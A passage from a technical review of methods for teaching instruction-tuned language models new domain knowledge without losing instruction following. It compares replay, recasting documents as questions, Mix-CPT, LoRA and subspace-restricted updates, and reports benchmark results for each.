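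The synthetic questions also account for much of what the models learned. One experiment compared a model trained only on the manual's text with one also trained on questions from chapters 1 to 3. The added questions raised closed-book accuracy by 26.4 points on those chapters and by 2.7 points on the remaining two. The DKL results therefore do not measure how much models can learn from plain documents alone.

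DKL is meant to add knowledge without harming instruction following, but the study barely tests instruction following. Its general tests cover science, mathematics, reasoning and broad knowledge. Llama's average on these was 19.85 before training and 19.84 after, although individual scores moved by up to about 2 points. None of the tests checks word limits, output formats, refusals or multi-turn conversations. The judge in the main experiment also accepts extra information in an answer, so a model would not lose points for ignoring a request for brevity.

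Jindal and colleagues, by contrast, report IFEval scores but did not test their models with questions about the new documents. Their results fit well with DKL's, but the two studies used different models and very different amounts of text. A convincing test would measure domain knowledge and instruction following in the same model at the same $\alpha$.

### Conditions and common failures

The method needs the original base weights to calculate the residual and to train $\Delta_{\text{domain}}$ from the right starting point, but developers sometimes withhold them. *Effective Domain Adaptation of Instruction-Tuned LLMs for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (Zhang, Mai and Flek) gives Microsoft's Phi-4 as an example and attributes such decisions to worries about the safety of models without post-training.

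The two changes must also come from models with a common ancestor. Addition combines weights by position, which makes sense only if weights in the same position do similar work in both models. Even with the same size and architecture, two models that started from different random weights can do the same job with their internal parts arranged differently, so adding a change from one to the other would alter the wrong weights.

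A common ancestor can be enough for weight arithmetic to work, even after one model has had a lot of further training. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B into a model that reads bytes instead of tokens. They replaced its input and output components and trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens. They then subtracted the base Olmo 3 weights from those of a version that had learned instruction following through reinforcement learning, and added the difference to the converted model's middle layers. The converted model's IFEval score rose from 31.1 to 67.4, about the same as the reinforcement-trained version's 66.9.

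This is evidence that the effects of reinforcement learning aren't always fragile, since they still worked in a model whose weights had changed considerably. But most of the training text came from Olmo 3's own pre-training data, and the conversion aimed to preserve the original model's behaviour. Forty billion tokens of unfamiliar medical or legal text might move the weights in less compatible directions.

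Adding tokens for a new language or field changes the size of the embedding tables, so subtraction fails for those layers. Huang, Li and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B. They left out the input and output embeddings and added half the residual to the remaining layers. The result scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version. Minixhofer and colleagues warn that this approach depends on whether the instruction-tuned layers still work with the base model's embeddings, which they found was usually the case, especially in larger models.

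Bhushan and colleagues found that the best value of $\alpha$ depended heavily on the data, and they know of no theory that predicts it. The length of training matters too. When they trained Llama on the first manual for 60 passes, the combined model's accuracy peaked partway through and then slowly declined.

Trying several values of $\alpha$ takes little compute, because they all use the same $\Delta_{\text{domain}}$ and each trial needs only an addition and a round of tests. With $\gamma = 1$, setting $\alpha = 0$ should reproduce the original instruction-tuned model exactly, which checks that the files match. Each remaining value should be tested on the closed-book questions, IFEval and the refusal tests. DKL chose $\alpha$ by question answering alone, but the value at which a model recalls the most facts may be too high if the model also has to follow instructions.

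## Preparing the training data

Weight arithmetic requires the base model, which some developers don't release. Someone who has only the instruction-tuned version can still choose its training data. Training on plain documents gives a model no practice in answering requests, and a fact that appears only once is hard for the model to recall when a question words it differently. Changing the training data can help with both problems.

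Suppose a hospital has this rule about an invented drug: "The pharmacy stores velmorin at 4 °C. Nurses discard an opened vial after six hours." The table shows several ways to turn the rule into training examples, and two other kinds of example to train on alongside those.

| Form | Prompt or context, not counted in the loss | Text counted in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain document | None | The two sentences |
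| Document with context | Hospital pharmacy, storage rules for velmorin | The two sentences |
| Paraphrase | None | Velmorin belongs in storage at 4 °C. Six hours after opening a vial, nurses throw it away. |
| Masked phrase | Complete the masked words: Nurses discard an opened vial (blank). | after six hours |
| Knowledge tuple | Extract knowledge tuples (subject, verb, object) from: Nurses discard an opened vial after six hours. | (nurses, discard, vial) |
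| Question and answer | How long after opening a velmorin vial should a nurse discard it? | Six hours. |
| Replay of general text | None | An encyclopedia passage about glaciers |
| Replay of chat | Write two lines about rain without using commas. | The original model's own answer |

### Replay of general text

The simplest kind of replay adds ordinary text to the domain documents. *DACP* (2025) adapted a model to summarise phone conversations, using a mix of 25 billion domain tokens and 25 billion tokens of educational web pages. Like the domain documents, web pages give a model little practice in following instructions. The researchers also prepared 84,585 instruction examples for later fine-tuning, including general requests meant to preserve that ability.

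Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve learning of the new material. People usually add replay to limit forgetting and expect it to slow this learning down. Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text, then on 4 million tokens of instruction data, mathematics or code, keeping the total number of training steps fixed.

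They express the benefit as data efficiency. An efficiency of 2 means the comparison method would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss. The first column of results compares replay with ordinary fine-tuning. The other two use a stronger comparison, in which both stages share one learning-rate schedule.

| Target data | Replay during fine-tuning | Replay in one continuous run | Best schedule, which may also move target data earlier |
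|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Kotha and Liang suggest that replay helps because it slightly steadies the unstable first steps of fine-tuning and makes the model less likely to overfit a small set of target data. In their code experiment, replay stopped helping once the first training stage contained 75% of the target data. Replay should therefore be most useful for material the model has rarely seen, such as a hospital's own protocols.

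Adding general data also helped larger models. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, adding general text improved its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. The instruction-tuned version scored 32.9% on web navigation after training on human demonstrations alone, and adding general chat data improved this by up to 4.5%.

If replay data makes up a share $\rho$ of the mix, training on the same amount of target data takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps as it would without replay. A mix that is half replay therefore doubles the number of steps.

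Kotha and Liang measured only the target task, so their results don't show whether the models kept their earlier abilities. A poor substitute for the original training text could harm those abilities, as Olmo 3's data did in Marek and colleagues' Llama experiment.

### Replay generated by the model

Text that the model generates itself is a safer substitute. Marek and colleagues show why by splitting the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$ into two terms:

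$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\log \pi_0(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\log \pi(y)\big].$$

The first term depends only on the original model, so training can't change it. The second term, including its minus sign, is the ordinary next-token loss on text sampled from the original model, so lowering that loss brings the new model's predictions closer to the original's. Lowering the same loss on text from another source moves the predictions towards that source instead.

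An instruction-tuned model may be unable to write realistic user prompts, because SFT usually excludes them from the loss. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text. The model produced documents like those in pre-training data, including a clinical trial report, a history of the Cinderella story and some Python code.

For replay of chat, someone still has to collect prompts and have the original model answer them, as Thinking Machines did.

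In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) combines this kind of replay with original training data. Jupiter-N is a version of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, adapted for Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Nvidia has published Nemotron's post-training data, so Drayson could reuse 15,000 instruction-following conversations from it. He added about 8,200 of Nemotron's own answers to general chat prompts and about 2,100 longer examples of its reasoning.

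Replay made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal examples were very long. A replay percentage can therefore be misleading without its unit, examples or tokens.

Nemotron can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, and Drayson tested both modes:

| Test | Nemotron, no reasoning | Jupiter-N, no reasoning | Nemotron, reasoning | Jupiter-N, reasoning |
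|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 79.9 | 81.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 37.4 | 41.8 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Harmful agent tasks completed (lower is better) | 78.6 | 73.4 | 55.4 | 53.8 |

The model kept its ability to follow instructions while its score on a Welsh knowledge test rose from 56.0 to 61.3. Besides using replay, Drayson protected this ability by training a small LoRA adapter at a low learning rate and formatting every example as a conversation. Even the Welsh legislation and parliamentary records became requests to translate a passage, so the result provides little evidence about training on plain documents.

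Drayson's trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron suggest that self-generated replay doesn't always preserve a model's existing performance. With reasoning on, the IFEval score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 without replay but only to 88.2 with it. The mathematics score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without replay and to 81.1 with it. With reasoning off, the IFEval score fell from 83.7 to 80.0 despite replay, and to 76.9 after Drayson added Welsh data.

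These losses led Drayson to include original conversations in the final mix. He warns that the trials don't isolate the effect of replay, because other training settings changed between them. The large model had no comparison run without the original conversations, so their contribution there is also unknown.

### Documents recast as requests and replies

*IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) turns the training documents themselves into requests and replies, whereas replay trains the model to answer requests about unrelated material. The method doesn't require the base model's weights, or another language model to write the examples. Software splits each document into sentences and analyses their grammar, and a fixed template produces the request.

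Three objectives were tested. In masked token prediction, the model fills in one randomly chosen hidden token. In masked phrase prediction, it fills in a whole hidden phrase, such as "after six hours". In the third objective, the model extracts (subject, verb, object) tuples from a sentence and also writes the sentence from its tuples.

The tuples can omit important details. In the velmorin example, (nurses, discard, vial) leaves out the six-hour limit. The reverse task trains the model to write "six hours", but the model can't work out that number from the prompt.

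Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on news articles and scientific papers, then asked the models questions about those texts. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matched a reference answer.

| Training | Llama, news | Llama, science | Qwen, news | Qwen, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 39.5 | 28.7 | 37.5 |
| All weights, plain text | 0.2 | 39.4 | 28.8 | 37.1 |
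| All weights, masked token | 35.5 | 39.7 | 31.7 | 38.6 |
| All weights, masked phrase | 35.6 | 40.1 | 30.4 | 37.9 |
| All weights, tuples | 36.8 | 40.0 | 29.4 | 38.3 |
| LoRA, plain text | 37.2 | 39.9 | 29.3 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, masked token | 28.1 | 39.2 | 31.9 | 38.6 |
| LoRA, masked phrase | 38.6 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| LoRA, tuples | 34.3 | 39.3 | 29.5 | 38.6 |

The instruction format did better than plain text in 19 of 24 comparisons. All five exceptions came from Llama with LoRA, where plain text worked well. The most extreme result is Llama's drop to 0.2 after full training on plain news text, but each figure comes from a single run. Most of the other differences are small, and the science test has only 500 questions.

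The masked-token objective can also sharply lower a model's score. In an earlier draft, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama with it on the Wikipedia passages behind SQuAD, a reading test that expects short exact answers. Llama's score fell from 76.5 to 40.4. Training on one-token replies may have made its answers too short, though the researchers didn't test this in the draft. Masking phrases instead left the score almost unchanged at 76.6, and they think the model had probably seen the passages before.

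IKnow aims to preserve instruction following, but Zhang and colleagues tested only question answering, and only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Context-aware continual pre-training changes the documents less. Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications*, put a short context $C$ before each document and leave it out of the loss:

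$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid C, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The first tokens of a document usually have a high loss because the model has little context for predicting them. For example, almost any product could follow "The pharmacy stores". Dashore and colleagues argue that training on such tokens produces large, inconsistent updates that contribute to forgetting, and that adding context reduces these updates.

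The formula has the same form as the SFT loss, with the context in place of the prompt and the document in place of the answer. But the context describes the document rather than requesting it, and this training did not produce a usable assistant. The researchers, from the bank Capital One, enlarged Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 10 billion parameters and trained it on about 5 trillion tokens. They then merged it with the original model to limit forgetting.

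Before SFT and preference training, the model failed nearly all of the full customer-service scenarios, which Dashore and colleagues attribute to weak instruction following. Those two stages then raised its pass rate to 100%. The results compare training stages, so they don't measure how much the added context helped.

### Paraphrases and synthetic questions

Small collections often need more text as well as a better format. Yang and colleagues and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) both recommend training on a larger synthetic collection made from the original one. *SPA* (2026) similarly prompts a language model to expand the documents, which doesn't require knowing the eventual questions.

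*KItCAT* (2026) makes training text more varied by altering random tokens in the context the model predicts from. The researchers think this keeps the model from relying on accidental patterns in the wording. They describe the method as complementary to synthetic paraphrases.

Paraphrases can introduce errors. A generator might rewrite the velmorin rule as "Keep an opened vial at 4 °C for up to six hours." This sounds reasonable, but the original doesn't give a storage temperature for an opened vial. Checking the numbers would not catch the mistake, because both match the original. Someone has to compare at least a sample of the paraphrases with the originals.

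Synthetic questions also cover facts unevenly. *PASTA* (2026) trains on both paraphrases and generated question-answer pairs, and notes that generating many pairs produces many similar ones, which the researchers expect to work like paraphrases. These near-duplicates may strengthen a model's knowledge of the facts they cover, but they don't teach it the rest. For example, ten questions about velmorin's storage temperature won't teach a model when to discard a vial.

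This matters because a question may not help much beyond its own subject. DKL's much larger gains on the chapters with added questions suggest as much. One remedy is to list the facts in each passage and generate questions for every fact, instead of asking for a fixed number per document. The test questions need the same coverage. If one generator writes both sets, it may miss the same facts in each, and the test will not reveal the gap.

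### Questions before documents

In 2024, the standard way to add knowledge to a base model was to train it on documents and then on questions. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained on the questions first. They reasoned that a model that had learned what people ask would store facts from later documents more usefully.

Llama 2 was tested on 256 new Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, with about five questions per article written by a language model. The training questions came from 1,720 other film articles, so Llama 2 never trained on questions about the test films. In the table, "practice" refers to those 1,720 articles, and the scores are percentages of exact answers.

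| Training order | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test documents only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| Practice and test documents, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Everything mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then test documents | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions and documents together, then test documents | 45.4 | 62.7 |

The best order for the 7B model was practice questions alone, then practice questions and documents together, then the test documents. With this order, the model scored 48.1%. The method also helped when the practice articles covered subjects other than film, scoring 36.9% compared with 23.6% for the standard recipe.

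Pairing questions with their own documents seems to matter more than which comes first. For the 7B model, training on questions alone before the test documents scored only one point higher than training on just the test documents. When training cycled through the practice data three times, placing each question before its document scored 45.9%, and placing it after scored 43.2%. The order mattered much more when all three repetitions of a question came together, with 38.2% for questions first and 27.2% for documents first.

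After several passes over plain documents, the models struggled to keep to the question-and-answer format, so Jiang, Sun and colleagues added 64 question-answer pairs to the document training. They intended the pairs to preserve one simple format, and this isn't evidence that 64 examples could protect all the instruction following that IFEval tests.

Later work suggests that strict ordering is less important. Han and colleagues mixed synthetic questions with synthetic documents, and models trained on the mixture often outperformed retrieval. Kotha and Liang cite the 2024 study as arguing that models need instruction data during pre-training, and reply that good late training may be enough for some tasks.

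Their own results only partly support that reply. For code, changing the second stage alone gave the full benefit of the best schedule, but for instruction data it gave only 46% of the benefit, measured on a logarithmic scale. The two studies also test different things, since Jiang, Sun and colleagues put their questions before continual pre-training, not in the original pre-training.

### Mix-CPT: knowledge first, format later

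If questions help a model learn from documents, they might not need to be about the same field as the documents. *Mix-CPT* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) mixes domain documents with general instruction data, which is easier to find than questions about a specialised field. The model then learns the chat format separately, from a small number of examples.

In a 2024 preprint, Jiang, Li and colleagues first remove the chat template and train on each request and answer as ordinary text. The training mix includes about 326,000 instruction examples and the preferred answers from 64,000 preference pairs. They then restore the template and reuse 10,000 of the instruction examples for SFT and 5,000 of the pairs for DPO. Because the model has already trained on this material, it mainly has to learn the format.

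The first stage also limits forgetting by using a frozen copy of the original model. At each position, the method swaps the probabilities that the copy gives to its most likely token and to the correct one. Suppose the correct token after "Nurses discard an opened vial after" is "six", and the copy gives "use" a probability of 0.5, "one" 0.2 and "six" 0.05. The swap gives "six" 0.5 and "use" 0.05, and leaves "one" at 0.2. Ordinary training would push "six" towards 1 and everything else towards 0. Mix-CPT's loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and one that draws the model towards the swapped probabilities.

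On base models, the mix prevented some of the damage from training on plain documents. Training Llama 3 8B on code alone lowered its coding score from 42.3 to 35.6, while Mix-CPT raised it slightly to 42.8. The mix scored 42.4 without the frozen copy, so most of the difference came from the instruction data. In a medical test, training on PubMed alone lowered the score for questions about research abstracts from 59.8 to 56.7, while Mix-CPT raised it to 63.4.

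The finished chat models are a harder test. The usual sequence in this table is document training, then full SFT, then full DPO. The conversation score comes from GPT-4's ratings of replies, rescaled to a 100-point scale. The official chat models had no extra domain training.

| Model and domain | Domain: official chat | Domain: usual sequence | Domain: Mix-CPT | Conversation: official chat | Conversation: usual sequence | Conversation: Mix-CPT |
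|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia | 47.0 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 80.4 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 50.9 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 80.4 | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 63.3 | 51.8 | 52.7 | 80.4 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, Wikipedia | 37.4 | 30.3 | 34.6 | 82.6 | 75.9 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, mathematics | 67.1 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 82.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, code | 72.3 | 62.7 | 64.8 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 76.8 |

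Mix-CPT usually beat the standard sequence in the target domain. It improved Llama's conversation score by 1 to 2 points but did not clearly improve Qwen's. The official chat models scored highest in every comparison, even in the domains the others had trained on, so replacing the developer's instruction tuning with open data lowered scores by more than Mix-CPT raised them.

That comparison may be unfair to Mix-CPT as a way to add knowledge because, as Jiang, Li and colleagues acknowledge, the original models may already have trained on some of these public datasets. They would have more to learn from a hospital's private protocols. The results also changed a good deal between versions of the study. With Llama, Mix-CPT's lead over the usual sequence on Wikipedia questions fell from 22 points in the preprint to 5 in the published paper.

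### What each method needs and how it fails

Most of these methods need only a released chat model. The exceptions are Mix-CPT and training on questions first, whose main experiments started from base models.

| Method | Data and models needed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of general text | Original training text or a close substitute | Little practice in answering; an unfamiliar substitute can increase forgetting |
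| Replay of original chat data | The developer's post-training data | Developers often keep it private |
| Self-generated replay | The original model, plus prompts for chat replay | Protects only what the samples exercise; repeats the model's errors |
| IKnow | Grammar-analysis software | Very short replies; tuples that omit details |
| Context-aware training | A short context for each document | Weak instruction following until later SFT |
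| Paraphrases | A generator model | Added or altered facts |
| Synthetic questions | A generator model | Uneven coverage |
| Questions before documents | Questions paired with similar documents | Little gain from questions alone in the smaller model |
| Mix-CPT | General instruction and preference data, and a frozen copy of the starting model | A weaker assistant than the developer's own |

To teach a released chat model the contents of a small private collection, a sensible first mix is paraphrases of the documents and questions about them, with the original model's chat answers as replay. The replay prompts should include word limits, required formats, multi-turn conversations, and requests the model ought to refuse. Ordinary chat prompts rarely require an answer in exactly three bullet points, so replaying them may do little to preserve the model's ability to follow such instructions.

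## Limiting how far the weights move

Training less is an easy way to protect instruction following, because a model forgets nothing if its weights don't change. One can limit how far the weights move by lowering the learning rate, stopping sooner, training a small LoRA adapter, or freezing some of the weights. These methods may give a better balance between domain knowledge and instruction following, or they may preserve instruction following only because the model learns less about the domain.

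### Comparing curves

One run of each method can't settle the question. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its protocols in four ways:

| Training | Protocol questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, high learning rate | 66 | 45 |
| All weights, medium learning rate | 60 | 68 |
| All weights, low learning rate | 48 | 80 |
| LoRA | 54 | 74 |

A learning rate between the medium and low rates would probably have done as well as LoRA. The LoRA run scored 29 points higher on IFEval than the high-rate run and 12 points lower on knowledge, but on a plot of one score against the other, it lies halfway along the line between the medium-rate and low-rate runs. If LoRA had scored 60 and 76, it would have been a real improvement, beating the medium-rate run by 8 points on IFEval with the same knowledge.

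Each method therefore needs several runs, with different learning rates and lengths, to trace its own curve of learning against forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares starting models this way, by the best combinations of learning and forgetting that each can reach. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a replay method with the curve for tuned, fixed replay mixes, and reports that the method matches or beats that curve.

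Watts and colleagues also show how two curves could differ. Near a minimum, the second-order expansion puts the rise in the old loss at about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the length of the total change to the weights and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. A lower learning rate mainly shortens $\Delta$, which also limits what the model learns. A lower $\kappa$ would let the weights move just as far with less harm. In the earlier toy example, the two equally long updates had curvatures of 9.1 and 1.9.

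Watts and colleagues lowered the curvature by pre-training small models with an optimiser that seeks flatter minima. When they trained one of these models, with 60 million parameters, on code, it forgot 80% less than an ordinary model at the same code loss. Pre-training can therefore improve the trade-off between learning and forgetting, but few people who adapt a model control how it was pre-trained.

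### Learning rate, tokens and passes

Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B at nine learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0003. Its scores on news questions peaked near 0.00003 and collapsed at higher rates, while its average on general benchmarks was still rising at 0.0003. General benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to the best rate for learning facts. IFEval scores might peak at yet another rate, but the study didn't include that benchmark.

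The researchers also counted how many answers changed in 191 comparisons across models, learning rates, datasets and LoRA ranks. The share that went from right to wrong was roughly 0.6 times the share that went from wrong to right, plus 2.5 percentage points. A run that corrected 20% of answers would also make about 14.5% wrong that had been right. No run made large gains with almost no losses.

They attribute this to facts sharing directions in the weights, so that storing one fact disturbs others. Guessing may explain part of it, because many questions were true/false and the counts include no correction for guessing like the one Harmon and colleagues use.

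Gains exceeded losses by most at rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005, which is a reasonable range to try first.

Longer training helped little. In the two models checked, scores levelled off within the first third of the run. Gemma gained no more from seven passes over 6 billion high-quality tokens than from one, and 40 billion tokens of broader text helped only one of three models. In Jindal and colleagues' directly trained models, however, IFEval scores kept falling as the number of tokens grew. Extra training may therefore keep damaging instruction following after the model has stopped gaining knowledge, which is a reason to save and test versions throughout the run.

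News events recur across many web pages, but a dosing rule in a small private collection may appear in only one document, so the model may need many passes or paraphrases to learn it.

### An early drop in scores

Stopping early can leave a model worse at domain tasks than when it started. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained OpenLlama 3B, a base model, on 50 billion tokens of medical web text. Its average score on four medical tests fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting point. The model became steadily better at predicting medical encyclopedia text throughout, so it was apparently learning medicine even while its test scores fell.

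They call this drop the stability gap, a term from research on image models. They explain it by dividing each update into a part that fits the model to the new material and a part that maintains general abilities, which the medical text still requires to some extent. The first part dominates early in training. As general abilities worsen, the second part grows and the scores recover. Scores on common-sense tests also fell and then recovered, which fits this account.

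Guo, Fu and colleagues shorten the drop by making several passes over a small subset instead of one pass over all the data, and by choosing the text most like a medical reference work. They also keep the proportions of the original pre-training sources but replace the general web pages with medical text.

| Training | Tokens | Average medical score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.2 |
| One pass over medical text | 50 billion | 37.4 |
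| The same, bottom five layers frozen | 50 billion | 36.5 |
| The same, top five layers frozen | 50 billion | 37.6 |
| Medical text with 10 billion tokens of replay | 50 billion | 39.5 |
| All three strategies | 20 billion | 40.7 |

Freezing layers, the most direct limit on weight movement in the table, gained almost nothing over ordinary training. Replay alone produced 3.3 of the 4.5 points that the full recipe gained. The full recipe also contains about 18% non-medical text, so the choice of data contributed at least as much to its gain as the smaller number of tokens did.

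The drop is hard to interpret. The original model scored about 25% on three of the four tests, which is chance level with four options. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the fourth test, PubMedQA, which gives the model a research abstract and a question about it. The study also lists two learning rates for this model, 0.0003 and 0.00003, and reports that the higher one harms it. If the 50-billion-token run used the higher rate, that could explain part of the drop.

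Results for Llama 3 8B are mixed as well. Its medical average fell slightly after training with the three strategies. Guo, Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the tests' training questions, and its average reached 76.7. With the same fine-tuning, a version trained on 50 billion medical tokens in the ordinary way scored 70.8, and one with no medical pre-training scored 69.8. About five of the six points between the first two versions came from one test, MedMCQA, where they scored 81.4 and 61.8.

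Although the study discusses instruction following, it has no test like IFEval. An IFEval score that falls early in a run may not fully recover. At Thinking Machines, the score recovered slightly as the learning rate declined but never returned to its original level.

### LoRA and what it restrains

LoRA limits the directions in which weights can move. For a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it trains two narrow matrices and uses

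$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Software usually multiplies $BA$ by a constant, $\alpha/r$. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

The rank $r$ limits how many independent patterns the update can contain. With $r = 1$, every row of $BA$ is a multiple of the same row. If $B$ is the column (1, 2) and $A$ is the row (3, −1), the update has rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Training can't change the ratio between the entries in one row without changing it in the other.

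LoRA trains $r(d + k)$ numbers in place of $d \times k$. For a layer whose weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, the counts are:

| Training | Numbers trained | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| All weights | 16,777,216 | 100% |

LoRA limits the rank of the weight update but not its size, so with a high enough learning rate or $\alpha$ it can move the weights as far as full training does. It also doesn't restrict the update to directions in which the loss on the old data is flat, so nothing in the method itself guarantees a better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

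Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, made the comparison that later work usually starts from. In its continual pre-training runs, they trained the Llama 2 7B base model on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They measured learning with programming problems or school arithmetic, and retention with the average of three tests of common sense and science. These are the scores after 20 billion tokens:

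| Training | Code: learning | Code: retention | Maths: learning | Maths: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 63.5 | 15.8 | 63.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 62.6 | 16.3 | 62.7 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 | 20.2 | 61.6 |
| All weights | 26.3 | 54.5 | 29.3 | 61.8 |

The title describes the code results well, but testing whether LoRA improved the balance between learning and retention requires comparing runs that learned about the same amount. Full training reached 21.8 on code after 4 billion tokens, with retention of 59.9. LoRA at rank 256 reached 22.4 with retention of 61.7, about two points higher, but needed five times as many tokens.

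LoRA did worse in maths. Its best run scored 20.3 after 16 billion tokens, with retention of 62.0. Stopping full training early, at 4 billion tokens, gave better results on both measures, with a score of 22.4 and retention of 62.9.

The code runs may understate how well LoRA can perform. Biderman and colleagues used the same learning rate for LoRA and full training in those runs, although on instruction data they found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full training. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instruction data, and plain LoRA scored 15.3 on IFEval at one setting and 27 to 28 at all the others. With a tuned rate, it did about as well as the DoRA variant.

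*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) summarises later results as showing that LoRA often, but not always, causes less forgetting than full training. It adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to earlier abilities. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, find that LoRA updates use far fewer directions than their rank allows. Training the updates to use more directions can improve the balance between learning and forgetting, depending on the settings.

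Öncel and colleagues found almost no difference between LoRA and full training on recent web text. On questions about new events, Llama 3.2 3B scored 48.4 before training, 53.4 after LoRA training at rank 256, and 54.0 after full training. On questions about older events, all three versions scored between 53.0 and 53.7, so LoRA did not preserve noticeably more of this knowledge than full training. LoRA saved memory but not time. None of these document-training studies used IFEval, and at Thinking Machines, LoRA did not prevent IFEval scores from falling.

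### Protecting chosen parts of the weights

A more selective approach freezes the weights that old abilities depend on most. *ADEPT* (2025) adds capacity in layers that matter less for general ability and gives different groups of weights different learning rates. It reports better domain scores and retention than its baselines in continual pre-training.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) freezes one group of weights at a time during continual pre-training, and traces forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that never appear in the new data. A token's output embedding helps determine how probable that token is. Plain documents contain no end-of-turn tokens, so this could be one way a chat model loses its tendency to end its replies. However, the study measured loss on text such as English and code, not chat behaviour.

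Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, propose Subspace Tuning, which protects directions instead of individual weights. It splits each weight matrix into components, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. The columns of $V_k$ and $U_k$ are the input and output directions of the $k$ strongest components. The method replaces each proposed update $\Delta W$ with

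$$(I - U_k U_k^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I - V_k V_k^\top),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This removes everything that reads from or writes to a protected direction. For example, if $W$ has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, protecting the stronger component leaves only the bottom-right entry of the update.

By default, the method protects 99% of the components. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that leaves 41 free directions on each side, or 1,681 adjustable numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains about 78 times as many. Recalculating the directions during training, which Chavan and colleagues call refreshing, frees new ones but weakens the protection.

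The main experiments fine-tune a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on worked solutions to questions rather than pre-training it on raw documents. The original model scored 85.6 on IFEval.

| Field | Domain: original | Domain: SFT | Domain: no refresh | Domain: refresh every 10 steps | IFEval: SFT | IFEval: no refresh | IFEval: refresh every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 46.2 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
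| Finance | 70.5 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 75.3 | 33.1 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| Pathology | 78.3 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 11.6 | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| Medicine | 74.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 11.6 | 81.1 | 70.2 |

With refreshing, Subspace Tuning beat SFT on both measures in every field. Training without refreshing restrained the weights most. In the two medical fields, it preserved more of the model's instruction following but left the model below its original domain score.

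These comparisons use one learning rate, 0.00005, which may suit Subspace Tuning better than SFT. For finance, Chavan and colleagues also tried six combinations of learning rate and schedule. Subspace Tuning learned more in four of them and retained earlier abilities more reliably, but SFT got the highest domain scores, at the lowest learning rate. The researchers leave fully tuned curves to future work.

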